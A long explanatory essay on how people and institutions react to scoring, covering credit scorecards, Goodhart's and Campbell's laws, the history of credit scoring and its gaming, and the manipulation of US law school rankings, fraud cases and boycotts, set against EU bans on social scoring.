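# How people and institutions react to AI-driven scoring, and what bans on social scoring can change

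## What is a score, and why does it change what it measures?

A score is a number, rank or label that sums up a person or an organisation so that others can decide how to treat them. Credit scores, exam grades, university league tables and the star ratings of taxi drivers are examples. Lenders use scores to approve or refuse loans, and employers, insurers and landlords use them to choose among applicants. AI-driven scoring uses a system that learned from data how to turn facts about people into scores. Such systems now include language models, which can rate an essay or a job interview as well as a table of figures.

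People tend to change their behaviour when they know a score matters to them, and this can make the score a more or less accurate measure of them. Legislators also regulate scoring. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain harmful forms of social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits over time and treating them worse for it.

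### A small scorecard

Many lenders use a scorecard, a table that gives points for each fact about a person and adds them up to a score. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) and a colleague, Tabea Naeven, built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The scorecards predict default, which in this dataset means falling more than 90 days behind on a payment. The facts they use include monthly income and how many times the borrower had paid 30 to 59 days late in the past two years.

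| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| No late payment | +8 |
| One late payment | −13 |
| Two or more late payments | −29 |
| Monthly income up to 3,000 | −4 |
| Over 3,000, up to 5,000 | −3 |
| Over 5,000, up to 7,000 | 0 |
| Over 7,000, up to 10,000 | +3 |
| Over 10,000 | +5 |
| Income missing | +2 |

Suppose Anna earns 4,200 a month and has no late payments. Her total is −3 + 8 = 5. Boris earns 8,500 and has paid late once, so his total is 3 − 13 = −10. A full scorecard has more rows, such as credit card balances and other debts, and a fixed starting number (here 600) that is added to every applicant's total.

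Poretschkin scaled the points so that every 20 double the odds of repayment (the probability of avoiding default divided by the probability of default). Anna is 15 points ahead of Boris. If they are alike in everything else, her odds under the model are 2^(15/20), or about 1.7, times his, although he earns twice as much. The income column spans only nine points, while a first late payment lowers the score by 21, so no pay rise could make up for it.

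The lender needs a cut-off to turn a total into a decision. This is the score at which the decision changes, such as from refusal to approval. With a cut-off of zero on these two facts, Anna gets the loan and Boris does not. A cut-off also concentrates the incentive to raise a score among people just below it, because one more point can change their decision, while people far above it gain nothing from another point.

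### From a points table to a learned model

Poretschkin derived the points in the table from the records of past borrowers, though a lender could also write such a table by hand, from experience or prejudice. The method sorts borrowers into bands and compares each band's share of all non-defaulters with its share of all defaulters. In the 105,000 records used to build the scorecards, borrowers with no income on file made up 20.0% of the non-defaulters and 16.2% of the defaulters. The natural logarithm of 20.0/16.2 is 0.21, which is above zero, so the band earns positive points. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, then sets the weight of each fact relative to the others.

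How much of this work people leave to the data varies from one system to the next, and Poretschkin sorts systems into levels on that basis. At the lowest level a person writes every rule and the data alter nothing. In plain logistic regression a person fixes the form of the equation, and a fitting procedure finds the numbers in it. A decision tree, which splits people into ever smaller groups, goes further, since the procedure also works out where one group ends and the next begins. In a neural network, the kind of system to which language models belong, training shapes even the features, meaning the characteristics of the input from which the system computes its output. (Whether a simple scorecard counts as AI under EU law is a separate and unsettled matter.)

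A person drew the income bands in the table above. For the other scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm drew them and produced nine income rows instead of six. The bands for late payments were the same in both. The two scorecards performed almost identically. Given one random borrower who defaulted and one who did not, each scorecard ranked the one who did not default higher about 85% of the time. On this dataset, then, learning the bands from data improved performance very little. However, the dataset is small by the credit industry's standards, and the comparison did not test models that use hundreds of facts.

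For the people being scored, the larger difference is in what they can find out. Boris can see from the table how much a late payment lowers the score. A big learned model has no such row, because the effect of one fact may depend on many others. A late payment might lower the score a lot for a person with five credit cards and hardly at all for a person with one.

Language models can score letters, conversations and essays, which used to need a human reader. For example, an employer can give a model an interview transcript and ask it in ordinary words to rate the candidate's reliability from one to ten. Nobody has to decide beforehand which facts count or collect them on a form, and the employer may not need any records of past candidates. However, neither the employer nor the candidate can say in advance how much a given phrase will affect the score, so a candidate who wants a better one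 has to guess what to say.

### What a common measure leaves out

A lender's scorecard puts late payments and salary on a single scale, even though they are different sorts of thing. Sociologists call this commensuration, which Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". Prices are the most familiar case. School grades do the same for an essay on *Hamlet* and a page of algebra. Once different qualities are expressed as amounts of one measure, a lender can rank thousands of strangers in a moment and ask how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

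To produce a score, the lender has to discard information. Boris may have paid late because he was in hospital or because he could not be bothered, but he loses 21 points either way. An income of 4,200 from a permanent job earns the same number of points as 4,200 from one lucky month of freelance work. Adding a row for hospital stays would help Boris but still leave out the next applicant's circumstances, and if the scorecard kept everything about everyone, the lender could no longer use it to compare applicants.

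The total is nevertheless objective in the sense that the arithmetic is the same for every applicant and the clerk at the counter can't favour a friend. But people used their discretion earlier, when they designed the table. Poretschkin left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, required every band to hold at least 5% of the borrowers, and insisted that, among people with an income on file, a higher income should never earn fewer points. These choices are sensible, but another team could defend different ones, and some of those might put Boris on the other side of the cut-off. An applicant who receives only a total doesn't learn what choices were made or that others could have changed the result.

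Espeland and Stevens therefore treat commensuration as a form of power as well as a technique, and they ask what is at stake when people call something incommensurable, or beyond any common measure. Parents who refuse to name a price for their child are making a claim about what a child is. A law against scoring people rests on a similar claim, that some facts about a person should not be scored when officials or companies decide how to treat them.

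### Three ways to react

Reactivity is the change in people's behaviour that comes from being measured, observed or evaluated. It happens because people can discover that they are being measured and work out what the measurement is for. The idea comes from research methodology, where it is a problem because subjects who know that a psychologist is watching may stop behaving as they usually do. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) applied the idea to public measures, using media rankings of American law schools as its case.

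Sometimes people react to a score by improving what it measures. A driver whose insurer records every instance of hard braking may start to keep a longer distance from the car in front, which improves both the driving and the score. In other cases, only the score improves. A café owner who asks her cousins to post five-star reviews raises the café's rating, but the coffee stays the same. This is gaming, which means raising a score without improving the quality it should measure.

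Internalisation means adopting the standard behind a score as one's own aim, so that it guides conduct and self-image. A man buys a step counter because he wants to lose weight. A year later he considers a day with fewer than 10,000 steps a failure, and he paces the hallway at eleven at night to reach a number that nobody else will see. Internalisation can accompany improvement (he may well be fitter) or gaming, if he starts shaking the device while he watches television.

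Telling improvement from gaming can be harder than these examples suggest. Suppose Boris sets up automatic payments and never pays late again. If the lender wants punctual customers, he has become one. But if the lender used late payment as a sign that a borrower was short of money, the lender has lost that sign, and Boris's finances are the same as before. His score is then less informative than it was, even though he has cheated nobody.

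### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two laws from the 1970s describe what happens to a measure when people start to rely on it. One comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing the money supply. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in the 1984 reprint of his paper on the subject. Goodhart (1975) presented the British case in *Problems of monetary management* at a conference of Australia's central bank in Sydney, where he formulated the law that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

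Goodhart later explained what had prompted the remark, in an account that a central-banking blog carried as *goodharts law* (2018). The oil shock, high inflation and a property boom and bust had disturbed the economy in the early 1970s, so some weakening of the old statistical relationships was to be expected. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. He meant the law as a humorous, throwaway line. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that others have since read it much more broadly. People now usually cite it as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The original is narrower, since it concerns a relationship between quantities and does not require anyone to cheat.

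The row for missing income in the scorecard shows how such a collapse could happen. An applicant who earns 2,500 loses four points by stating it and gains two by leaving the box empty. The two points reflect past data, in which 5.5% of the borrowers with no income on file defaulted, compared with 8.8% of those in the lowest income group. But those borrowers presumably did not know that a blank would count in their favour. If a lender published the table and accepted blanks, the two points would give people on low incomes a reason to leave the box empty. As they joined the group with no income on file, its makeup would change and the 5.5% figure would soon be out of date.

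Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate government programmes, formulated his law in the mid-1970s. The more that decisions about society depend on a quantitative indicator, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was supposed to track. This damage to the activity itself goes beyond Goodhart. Campbell's examples include police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that they solve. Some officers failed to record complaints, or waited to record them until they had solved the case. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that the pressure also distorted sentencing, because a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, in many cases probably including ones he had not committed.

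Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal. He claimed only that the law held for the United States, though he suspected it was universal and pointed to Soviet factories that made the largest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when they set targets by number. He did not think the indicators were bad to begin with, and said school tests could be a good guide to achievement as long as teachers aimed at general competence. But in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, private contractors whose pay depended on test gains taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

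Campbell's most telling comparison is between Chicago's voting and census figures. People trusted the census and distrusted the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power. Until recently, nobody had used the census figures for political decisions, so nobody had much reason to tamper with them.

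If Campbell was right about Chicago, people react to any measure with high stakes, but a ban on social scoring forbids only one kind of score, defined by what goes into it and what people do with it. A bank that may no longer use one score still has to choose its borrowers, and applicants will still want to look good by whatever standard it uses next. A ban could still lower the stakes by breaking up a rating that affects many decisions. Someone who could be refused a loan, a flat and a job because of one rating has far more reason to react to it than to three separate judgements, so breaking it up may relieve some of the pressure. Whether bans do this, or only lead people to try to look good on a different and perhaps less visible measure, depends on what lenders, employers and officials do once the forbidden score is gone.

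## How did credit scoring turn a judgement of character into a number?

American merchants judged borrowers by reputation long before credit scores existed. In the early nineteenth century, a shopkeeper usually knew the people who owed him money, or knew somebody who did. New York wholesalers had a harder time because tradesmen they had never met came to the city every spring and autumn to buy stock on credit. Strangers could bring letters of recommendation from a clergyman or a lawyer, but Lauer notes in *The Good Consumer* (2008) that people could get these through persistence or collusion. The silk merchants Arthur and Lewis Tappan trusted such letters and lost heavily.

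### Reputation by post

The panic of 1837 left Lewis Tappan nearly bankrupt, and in 1841 he founded the Mercantile Agency to sell reports on the country's merchants. Local correspondents wrote down what they knew or had heard about the traders in their county. Most were lawyers, who received debt-collection business instead of pay. By the early 1870s the agency had more than 10,000 correspondents. Clerks copied the reports into ledgers and read summaries aloud to subscribers, who could not take a copy away.

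The reports covered what the trade later called the three C's: character, capacity (meaning experience and past success) and capital. One from 1852 describes Oliver Hutchins, a New York shoe dealer, as a "hard scrubbing" and industrious man who was out of debt. Hutchins then failed several times and went out of business in 1860. Another correspondent wrote that Charles Dull, a paper dealer, had a poor reputation as a man but would no doubt pay. A wholesaler in a distant city had to decide for himself how to weigh such a report. The correspondent had more discretion than the wholesaler because he chose which gossip to pass on, and his grudge could leave a man without credit.

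In 1857 a rival firm, Bradstreet, printed a book that reduced each report to a numerical summary. Tappan's agency, by then called R. G. Dun, followed in 1859, and in 1864 it gave capital its own column. A second column, "general credit", covered character and capacity, but Robert Dun told his New York office to keep it close to the capital rating. In practice, a merchant's money counted for more than his habits. Subscribers could now compare firms at a glance and apply one rule to all of them, but they saw the report behind a rating only if they visited the office. By 1886 the book rated a million individuals and firms. Supporters praised the agencies for frightening merchants into good behaviour, and one business magazine warned its readers that paying a single day late might weaken their credit.

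### Counting payments

City shopkeepers had the same trouble with strangers a generation later. In 1872 the Retail Dealers' Protective Association published a register of 50,000 people who lived or worked in New York and Brooklyn. The association used shops' own records of who had paid and when, rather than correspondents, and halved the fee for subscribers who sent in full lists of their customers. A rating of 1 meant that a customer was undoubtedly responsible, 2 that they paid punctually, and 3 that they were responsible but sometimes late.

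This removed much of the gossip but also made the rating harder to dispute. The association told people who complained, "We do not rate anyone," because it only passed on what the shops had reported. The shops reported in confidence, so a customer could only guess which one had given the bad report.

Lenders still judged character after they began using payment records. Department stores set up credit offices that interviewed applicants, and *'Lending by numbers'* (Marron, 2007) describes how staff looked for people who seemed "shifty", "seedy" or "flashy". They also asked about the applicant's neighbourhood. As late as 1951, a manual for credit bureaus ranked character above every other factor.

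### The first scorecards

*Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) dates the first points systems to the 1930s. The Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel and a few lenders gave applicants points for their occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood. The designers chose some of these facts because they seemed to indicate moral fibre. In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student, tried statistics instead. He sorted loans from several dozen banks and finance companies into good and bad, and worked out which borrower traits best separated the two. He found that the size of the down payment mattered more than income and that women were better risks than men, but lenders largely ignored him.

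In the late 1950s, William Fair and Earl Isaac, two operations researchers in California, wrote to fifty large lenders about credit scoring, and only one replied. Fair Isaac produced the first commercial credit scorecards for that company, American Investment of St. Louis, in 1958. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), which draws on interviews with people who built the early scorecards, reports that the designers used only addition because the clerks had no calculators.

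Before a clerk could add up a score, other people had to make many decisions. Fair Isaac's analysts went to the lender's offices and photographed paper files. For each loan, they recorded what the lender knew when the customer applied and how the loan later turned out. Housewives working at home for a few cents a file translated the handwriting into codes. One told Poon that this was the hard part, and another recalled finding it confusing that every company kept its payment logs differently. The analysts also had to define a "bad" borrower. One firm might mean a customer who had missed a single payment, and another a customer who had missed two in a year.

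Discretion therefore moved from the clerk at the counter to the analysts, the coders and the managers who set the cut-off. Some of the old judgements also survived in the data, because a lender's files recorded repayment only for people it had accepted. If an interviewer had turned someone away for looking seedy, no record could show whether that decision had been wrong.

Each scorecard cost about $32,000 and described only one lender's customers. A person who applied to three lenders could receive three different risk scores, and each score was used only for the application it was made for.

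### Laws that favoured statistics

Credit bureaus began to put their files on computers in the 1960s. Harry Jordan, the president of a Californian bureau, told a congressional hearing in 1968 that his company could retrieve any of its 20 million files in two minutes. He also said the company had no use for "qualitative opinion". Codes for payments 30, 60 or 90 days late were easier to share among thousands of lenders than opinions were, and computers could process them.

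Congress strengthened this preference. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 placed extra restrictions on reports that drew on interviews. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, with its later amendments, stopped lenders from considering sex, marital status, race, religion or national origin. Some lenders had done so openly. One points system gave seven points to white applicants, four to Hispanic applicants and none to black applicants.

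Regulation B, which put the second law into effect, defined a statistically sound scoring system and classed every other method as a "judgmental system". Marron argues that this gave lenders a new reason to use scores, since a lender accused of discrimination could produce the model and a paper trail. In 1979 Bill Fair told Congress that lenders used scoring in 20 to 30% of credit decisions. By 1990, 82% of banks had adopted scoring. The law probably does not explain all of that growth, because banks were also issuing credit cards to millions of people and needed a cheap way to screen them. In the early 1970s, Bank of America took about a week to decide on a card application.

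The ban removed race from the form but left facts correlated with it, such as the applicant's postcode. A statistical model made these proxies harder to spot. Kiviat cites figures from 2007 in which 52% of black Americans had scores in the lowest fifth, compared with 16% of white Americans. Pete McCorkell of Fair Isaac defended scoring by arguing that an accurate measure of risk has to reflect the uneven distribution of income, property, education and employment. He said that whether to compensate for this unevenness is a political question.

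In 1982 Noel Capon, a critic of the scoring systems, objected that judging people on correlation alone went against individual responsibility and due process. He wanted lenders to use only facts that help to explain repayment. This rule would have given rejected applicants better reasons. But someone would have had to decide which explanations were good enough, and the law had just encouraged lenders to take such decisions away from their staff.

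### One number for every lender

Fair Isaac used to advertise its scorecards as a way to avoid buying credit reports, which cost two or three dollars each. Around 1980 it began to build scorecards from the credit bureaus' files alone. These kept debts, credit limits and late payments but dropped income and occupation, which came from application forms. Banks used the scores to choose whom to send credit card offers, so they could now assess people who had not applied.

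Fair Isaac dates its first general-purpose FICO score to 1989, and by 1991 it had a scorecard running at each of the three national credit bureaus. The formulas differed because the bureaus held different data, but the company scaled them so that the same number meant the same level of risk at all three. Poon considers this a turning point. When every lender sees much the same number, risk looks like a property of the person, though it had earlier depended on which lender's customers the person was compared with.

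Lenders then used the score for more and more decisions. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys home loans from lenders, told them to use FICO scores and made 660 the line between prime and subprime loans. Fair Isaac had not expected this move. Lenders also began to set interest rates by score, so a person with a low score might still get a loan, but at a higher rate.

A shared score can also spread problems from one lender to the next. Limn's *systemic risk in consumer finance* describes how card companies, by reducing the credit they offered, lowered the scores and raised the monthly bills of customers who had not yet missed a payment. The falling scores then spread the credit cuts further.

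### Beyond lending

Car insurers now use credit scores to predict who will file a claim, landlords use them to predict who will pay the rent, and hospitals use them to decide which debts to pursue. Employers generally look at the credit report without a score. Credit bureaus had sold their files to employers and insurers for decades before scoring, and the 1970 law listed both uses as permissible. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls the newer practices "off-label use", a term for prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose. As a result of these practices, someone who falls behind on a loan may then pay more for car insurance and need a larger deposit to rent a flat.

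Kiviat studied how insurers and lawmakers argued over the use of credit data to price car insurance. Insurers argued that credit data predict claims, and that predicting claims is a legitimate part of their business. This argument spared them most of the regulation that critics wanted. Kiviat points out that it assumes a company may fairly decide what one person gets from how other people have behaved. Many lawmakers asked why an unpaid card bill should have anything to do with driving, and whether the driver deserved to pay more. A number of states compromised by letting insurers use credit data but requiring exceptions for people whose credit suffered through events such as serious illness, divorce or the death of a spouse. These exceptions are compatible with the insurers' statistics. A widow with unpaid bills might be as likely to file a claim as a spendthrift with an identical credit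 file, but lawmakers thought that only the spendthrift should be charged more for that risk.

That distinction supports a claim by the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, whose work Kiviat draws on. They argue that scoring brought previously excluded people into the credit market, then sorted them by the price and kind of loan they could get. Because the score reflects past conduct, a person's place in the market comes to look earned. The score does not show job losses, predatory loans or the lack of a rich relative.

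Poon's research suggests that credit scoring is not necessarily a judgement of character. Data & Society's *what lenders see* summarises her view that, to an engineer, credit scoring is a way of automating a process, and that operations researchers with military training invented it as one. A manager who uses scores to control the quality of a whole portfolio need not think that anyone in it is good or bad. Some later scores are also hard to see as moral judgements. Since the 1990s lenders have scored customers for profitability too, and a person can score well by being likely to miss payments and incur late fees.

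The objection is convincing about what the designers were doing, but weaker on how other people use the number. Lynn Moulton, who studied lending at banks and credit unions, found that staff often looked for the story behind a poor score, and that politeness and punctuality made an applicant seem less risky. Character was again influencing lending decisions, even though the scoring formula did not include it.

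### Gaming the formula

Fair Isaac long resisted telling people how it calculated their scores because it feared people would game the scores. California passed a law requiring disclosure, and in 2003 Congress gave all Americans the right to see their scores, for a fee.

The best-known trick, piggybacking, exploited an arrangement meant for families. A cardholder can add a spouse or child to an account as an authorised user, and the account's history then usually also appears on that person's credit report. By 2007, companies were charging strangers to be added as authorised users to the accounts of people with long, clean records. A buyer's score could jump without any change in how they handled money.

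Fair Isaac announced that year that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorised users. This would have stopped the trade but also hurt people who had used the arrangement honestly, such as wives whose only credit history was on a husband's card. Regulation B requires lenders to consider accounts that spouses share. In 2008 the company reversed its decision and said that it would count authorised users but limit the effect of purchased accounts. It did not disclose its method, so honest users could not check how the formula had classed them.

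### New data, old questions

About 45 million Americans had no credit score in the mid-2010s, because the major bureaus had no file on them or too little recent information. Lenders and scoring companies have since added rent, phone and utility payments, bank balances and cash flow to the data they use. The bureaus' own scoring company, VantageScore, competes with FICO. In June 2025 FICO announced scores that include "buy now, pay later" loans, and in July the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac said that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for mortgages they sell to the two companies. At the start of 2026, American lenders therefore had several competing formulas to choose from, and the same person can be prime under one and subprime under another.

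Some newer firms go much further. Kiviat lists models that use a borrower's college major, the time of day he makes phone calls, and whether he fills in forms in capital letters. Executives defend such data partly as science and partly as evidence of character, which Tappan's correspondents also judged. On one account, a person who cancels a prepaid phone may be trying to disappear. Lenders must still give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, but when a model has thousands of variables, they may struggle to find reasons that an applicant can understand, let alone act on.

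## How do universities react to being ranked?

University rankings order institutions by a combined score, and magazines or newspapers usually publish them once a year. *U.S. News & World Report*, an American magazine, printed its first college ranking in 1983, based on a reputation survey. It added statistics in 1988 and began ranking graduate and professional schools annually in 1990. Applicants use these lists to choose among schools they have never attended, much as New York wholesalers used Bradstreet's book to choose among distant shopkeepers.

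American law schools are the best-studied case, partly because one magazine ranked all of them and had no serious rival. In the early 2000s the sociologists Espeland and Sauder, who applied the idea of reactivity to rankings, interviewed deans, professors, and admissions and careers staff at more than 50 law schools, in person or by phone. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) combined 135 of these interviews with admissions figures for the country's accredited law schools. The interviews are good evidence of how administrators thought about rankings, but they can't show how common each practice was.

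### The formula

U.S. News published its weights, so every dean knew what counted. In 2003 they were as follows.

| Measure | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Reputation among academics | 25% |
| Reputation among practising lawyers | 15% |
| Median score on the LSAT, the law school admission test | 12.5% |
| Graduates employed after nine months | 12% |
| Median grades of new students | 10% |
| Main measure of spending per student | 9.75% |
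| Graduates employed at graduation | 6% |
| Ratio of students to faculty | 3% |
| Acceptance rate | 2.5% |
| Pass rate in the bar exam | 2% |
| Other spending per student | 1.5% |
| Books in the library | 0.75% |

The magazine rescaled the totals so that the top school, which was always Yale, scored 100. It numbered the first 50 schools and sorted the other 130 or so into three tiers, listing the schools in each tier alphabetically.

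The official weights don't always show how closely each measure tracks a school's rank. Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton, who studied the ranking for an association of law schools, found that the median LSAT score alone explained 90% of the differences in rank, presumably because most of the other measures rose and fell with it. A dean could also change the median LSAT score more easily than the school's reputation, because the school decides whom to admit. Since the formula used the median, a school with a median of 160 gained as much from an applicant with 161 as from one with 175.

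Schools in the middle of the rankings had very similar scores. Sauder and Lancaster calculated that about 68% of the top 50 changed rank in a typical year, mostly because of differences too small to mean anything.

### How a ranking changes what it ranks

Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms behind the schools' reactions. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. If a school drops a few places by chance, strong applicants may go elsewhere. Its median LSAT score then falls, which justifies the lower rank by the magazine's criteria.

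Sauder and Lancaster used data from 1996 to 2003 and compared each law school with itself in other years, which removed the effect of permanent traits such as location. Among the top 50, a rise of one place brought nearly 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more by 0.13 percentage points and the share of accepted students who enrolled by 0.18 points. Schools' acceptance rates fell by 0.2 points for each place they rose, but the top 50 did not change their tuition fees as their rank changed.

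A large drop in rank could reduce a school's applications. The University of Wisconsin's law school fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997, and its applications then fell by about 20%, from 1,915 to 1,536, compared with an average drop of 9% for top-tier schools. The number of applicants with LSAT scores above 160 fell by 170.

The evidence for a lasting spiral is weaker. Sauder and Lancaster estimated that each extra percentage point of high scorers among a school's applicants improved its later rank by about half a place. By their estimates, a school that fell ten places would lose 1.3 percentage points of high scorers and, as a result, fall a further 0.6 of a place. This leaves out donors and employers, who may also react, but the further drop is much smaller than the vicious circle some administrators described would produce. Richard Schmalbeck, who studied the reputation survey, found that a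 fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year.

Applicants may also care less about rankings than deans feared. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) described a study of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, which found that rankings mattered to students at the very top, around Harvard, Stanford and Yale, but much less below that. Both studies found that rank counts for more near the top, but they differ on how far down its influence reaches. Still, a dean who believes that applicants will go elsewhere has reason to act before any do.

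The other mechanism is commensuration, which means measuring different things on a common scale. A law school that trains working parents at night to practise in their home county is ranked on the same list as one that trains future Supreme Court clerks. The first school gets no credit for its mission, and its lower test scores look like a failure to match the second. Each school's rank also depends on its rivals, so a school can improve on every measure and still fall if others improve more.

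### Money, work and gaming

Espeland and Sauder grouped the effects of rankings on law schools into three kinds: schools moved money, redefined jobs and gamed the numbers. Much of the money went on advertising to the people who filled in the reputation survey. *Rating the rankings*, a summary of their research for general readers, reports that many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for professors and administrators elsewhere. One dean recycled them unopened. Most administrators admitted that they rarely read other schools' brochures and would rather have spent the money on teaching or scholarships, but they were afraid to stop sending their own. Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores.

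Careers staff, who used to advise students and build contacts with employers, now had to spend much of their time finding out whether every graduate had work. Some faced a conflict of interest when a student received a poor offer shortly before the statistics were due. The student might be right to wait for a better job, but accepting the offer would help the school's figures, and staff who failed to improve those figures risked losing their own jobs.

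The gaming ranged from the petty to the elaborate:

- One college gave new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for donating $1, which raised the share of alumni who gave money.
- Some schools encouraged or required professors to take their leave in spring, because the magazine counted faculty in the autumn.
- Others encouraged hopeless applicants to apply so that they could reject them and look more selective, or briefly hired their own unemployed graduates.
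- Law schools moved students with low test scores into part-time programmes, which the formula ignored until U.S. News began to count them in 2009.

It isn't always clear whether a better number came from improvement or gaming. Morriss and Henderson, in *Measuring Outcomes*, found that reported employment rates rose substantially in all four tiers between 1997 and 2006, and saw clear signs that schools were trying to maximise each employment measure. Some schools may have raised their rates by helping more graduates into work, and others only by counting them more thoroughly or paying them to sit in the library for a few weeks.

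A few deans thought the ranking did some good. One told the researchers that deans used to be able to "pontificate" about how great their programmes were, and that figures made it harder to fool people. He compared the ranking to a consumer magazine's car reviews, but knew that most of his colleagues disagreed. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited law schools signed a letter warning applicants about the rankings.

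### Why schools could not just go through the motions

Organisations often deal with outside demands by setting up a committee or writing a report without changing their daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland asked why law schools had not done this with the rankings, which their deans almost unanimously disliked.

Law schools respond differently to rankings than to accreditation, which is an official inspection. Accreditors come every few years, and a school can prepare for the visit and then return to normal. Rankings come out every year, and anybody can look them up. Students, alumni, employers and university presidents all react to them, so a dean can't just satisfy an inspector. Administrators also started checking their own decisions against the rankings. One dean said that almost everything his school did began with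 the question of how it would affect its ranking.

Sauder and Espeland took their idea of discipline from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how constant observation and comparison with a norm can train people to control their own conduct. They argued that anxiety about falling and the appeal of rising both led law school staff to internalise the ranking. Some schools celebrated a good year with champagne and bonuses. Even people who resisted became more involved with the ranking, because a dean who wanted to attack or exploit the formula first had to study it closely.

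Business schools could ignore any one ranking more easily than law schools could, because half a dozen major publications ranked them. A school that did badly in one ranking could advertise its place in another. For this reason Espeland and Sauder suggested, with some reluctance, that law schools might be better off with more rankings.

### False data

Some schools went beyond gaming the rankings and reported false figures. The University of Illinois law school admitted in 2011 that it had published inflated test scores and grades for several entering classes. Investigators blamed its admissions dean, and the American Bar Association fined the school $250,000.

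The most serious case was at Temple University's Fox School of Business in Philadelphia, whose online MBA U.S. News ranked first for four years running, up to 2018. The school had told the magazine that all its new students had submitted scores from the GMAT, a business admissions test, but only about a fifth had. This mattered because the ranking formula discounted a programme's average score if too few students had taken the test. Prosecutors said that a statistics professor had worked backwards from the rankings to find which figures would raise the school's place. He and another employee pleaded guilty. In 2021 a jury convicted the former dean, Moshe Porat, of fraud and conspiracy, and he was sentenced to 14 months in prison.

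Columbia University gave U.S. News incorrect figures, but nobody has established that it did so intentionally. It had risen to second place among national universities when Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician there, checked its figures in early 2022. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated from its public class listings that the share was between 63% and 67%. U.S. News removed Columbia from the list that summer. In September the university admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods and gave a new figure of 57%, and the magazine ranked it 18th. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students, without admitting wrongdoing.

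These cases probably don't show how common false reporting is. U.S. News relied largely on figures that schools reported about themselves, and the Columbia errors were discovered because a tenured professor with the right skills made the effort to check.

### Attempts to leave

Colleges have tried to withdraw from the U.S. News rankings for decades. Reed College in Oregon stopped sending data in 1995, and the magazine promptly moved it to the bottom tier. In 2007 twelve colleges refused to fill in the reputation survey, but this had little effect on the ranking.

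The largest boycott began in November 2022, when Yale Law School announced that it would no longer take part in the U.S. News rankings. Its dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula gave little credit for graduates in school-funded public-interest jobs and pushed schools to give scholarships to students with high test scores instead of students in need. Harvard Law School withdrew the same day, and dozens of other law schools followed. In January 2023, Harvard Medical School started a similar boycott among medical schools.

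U.S. News ranked the law schools anyway. It didn't need their help because the American Bar Association already required them to publish data on admissions, employment and bar exams. But it changed its formula. It halved the weight of reputation among academics to 12.5%, cut the weight of test scores and grades by more than half, dropped spending per student, and gave full credit for jobs that schools funded. It also raised the weight of employment ten months after graduation from 14% to 33%. Yale came first again, tied with Stanford.

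The boycott therefore did not get the schools out of the ranking, but it won the deans changes that years of letters had not. The new formula also gave schools a stronger reason to work on their employment figures. The magazine had no equally complete public source of data on medical schools. In 2024 it replaced their numbered ranks with tiers and left many schools that had withheld their data, including Harvard, unranked.

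A university can leave a ranking more easily when the ranking depends on its cooperation. The world ranking by *Times Higher Education*, a British magazine, includes only universities that submit data. The University of Zurich, which had been ranked 80th, left in 2024. According to Education.am, the university said that rankings reward universities for producing more publications rather than better ones.

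Sorbonne University (2025) announced that it would stop sending data to a magazine's university rankings from 2026. It argued that the rankings' data were not open, that outsiders could not reproduce the results, and that the indicators favoured prestige over student success and the long-term benefits of basic research. It had also signed a European agreement that advises against using university rankings to assess research. The decision will remove the Sorbonne from the magazine's rankings, but the rival Shanghai ranking can still include it without asking, because that ranking uses public records of prizes and publications.

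In February 2026 BITS Pilani, an Indian technical university, also withdrew from the Times Higher Education rankings. Its head, V. Ramgopal Rao, who had led a boycott by several of the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2020, called the method a "black box", according to Financial Express' *Why BITS Pilani withdrew from the Rankings* (2026). The university's statement, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *BITS Pilani Opts Out Of Times Higher Education (THE) Rankings Over Transparency*, described rankings as one of several useful benchmarks. But it wanted methods that others could check, because rankings now influence student choice, partnerships and funding.

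Only a handful of universities have left the ranking so far. The 2026 edition covered more than 3,100 universities in 136 countries, according to Insight Into Academia's *2026 Global Rankings Reveal Decline for U.S. Universities, Rise for Asia*. Times Higher Education also keeps changing the ranking to protect it from manipulation. In September 2026 it announced a cap on self-citations for the 2028 edition (*Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality*).

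People keep using a ranking after a university withdraws from it. Yale and the Sorbonne risked little by leaving because applicants already knew their names. A little-known university that leaves loses one of the few ways a student abroad might find it, and readers may suspect it left because it expected a bad result.

### Does this apply to people scored by AI?

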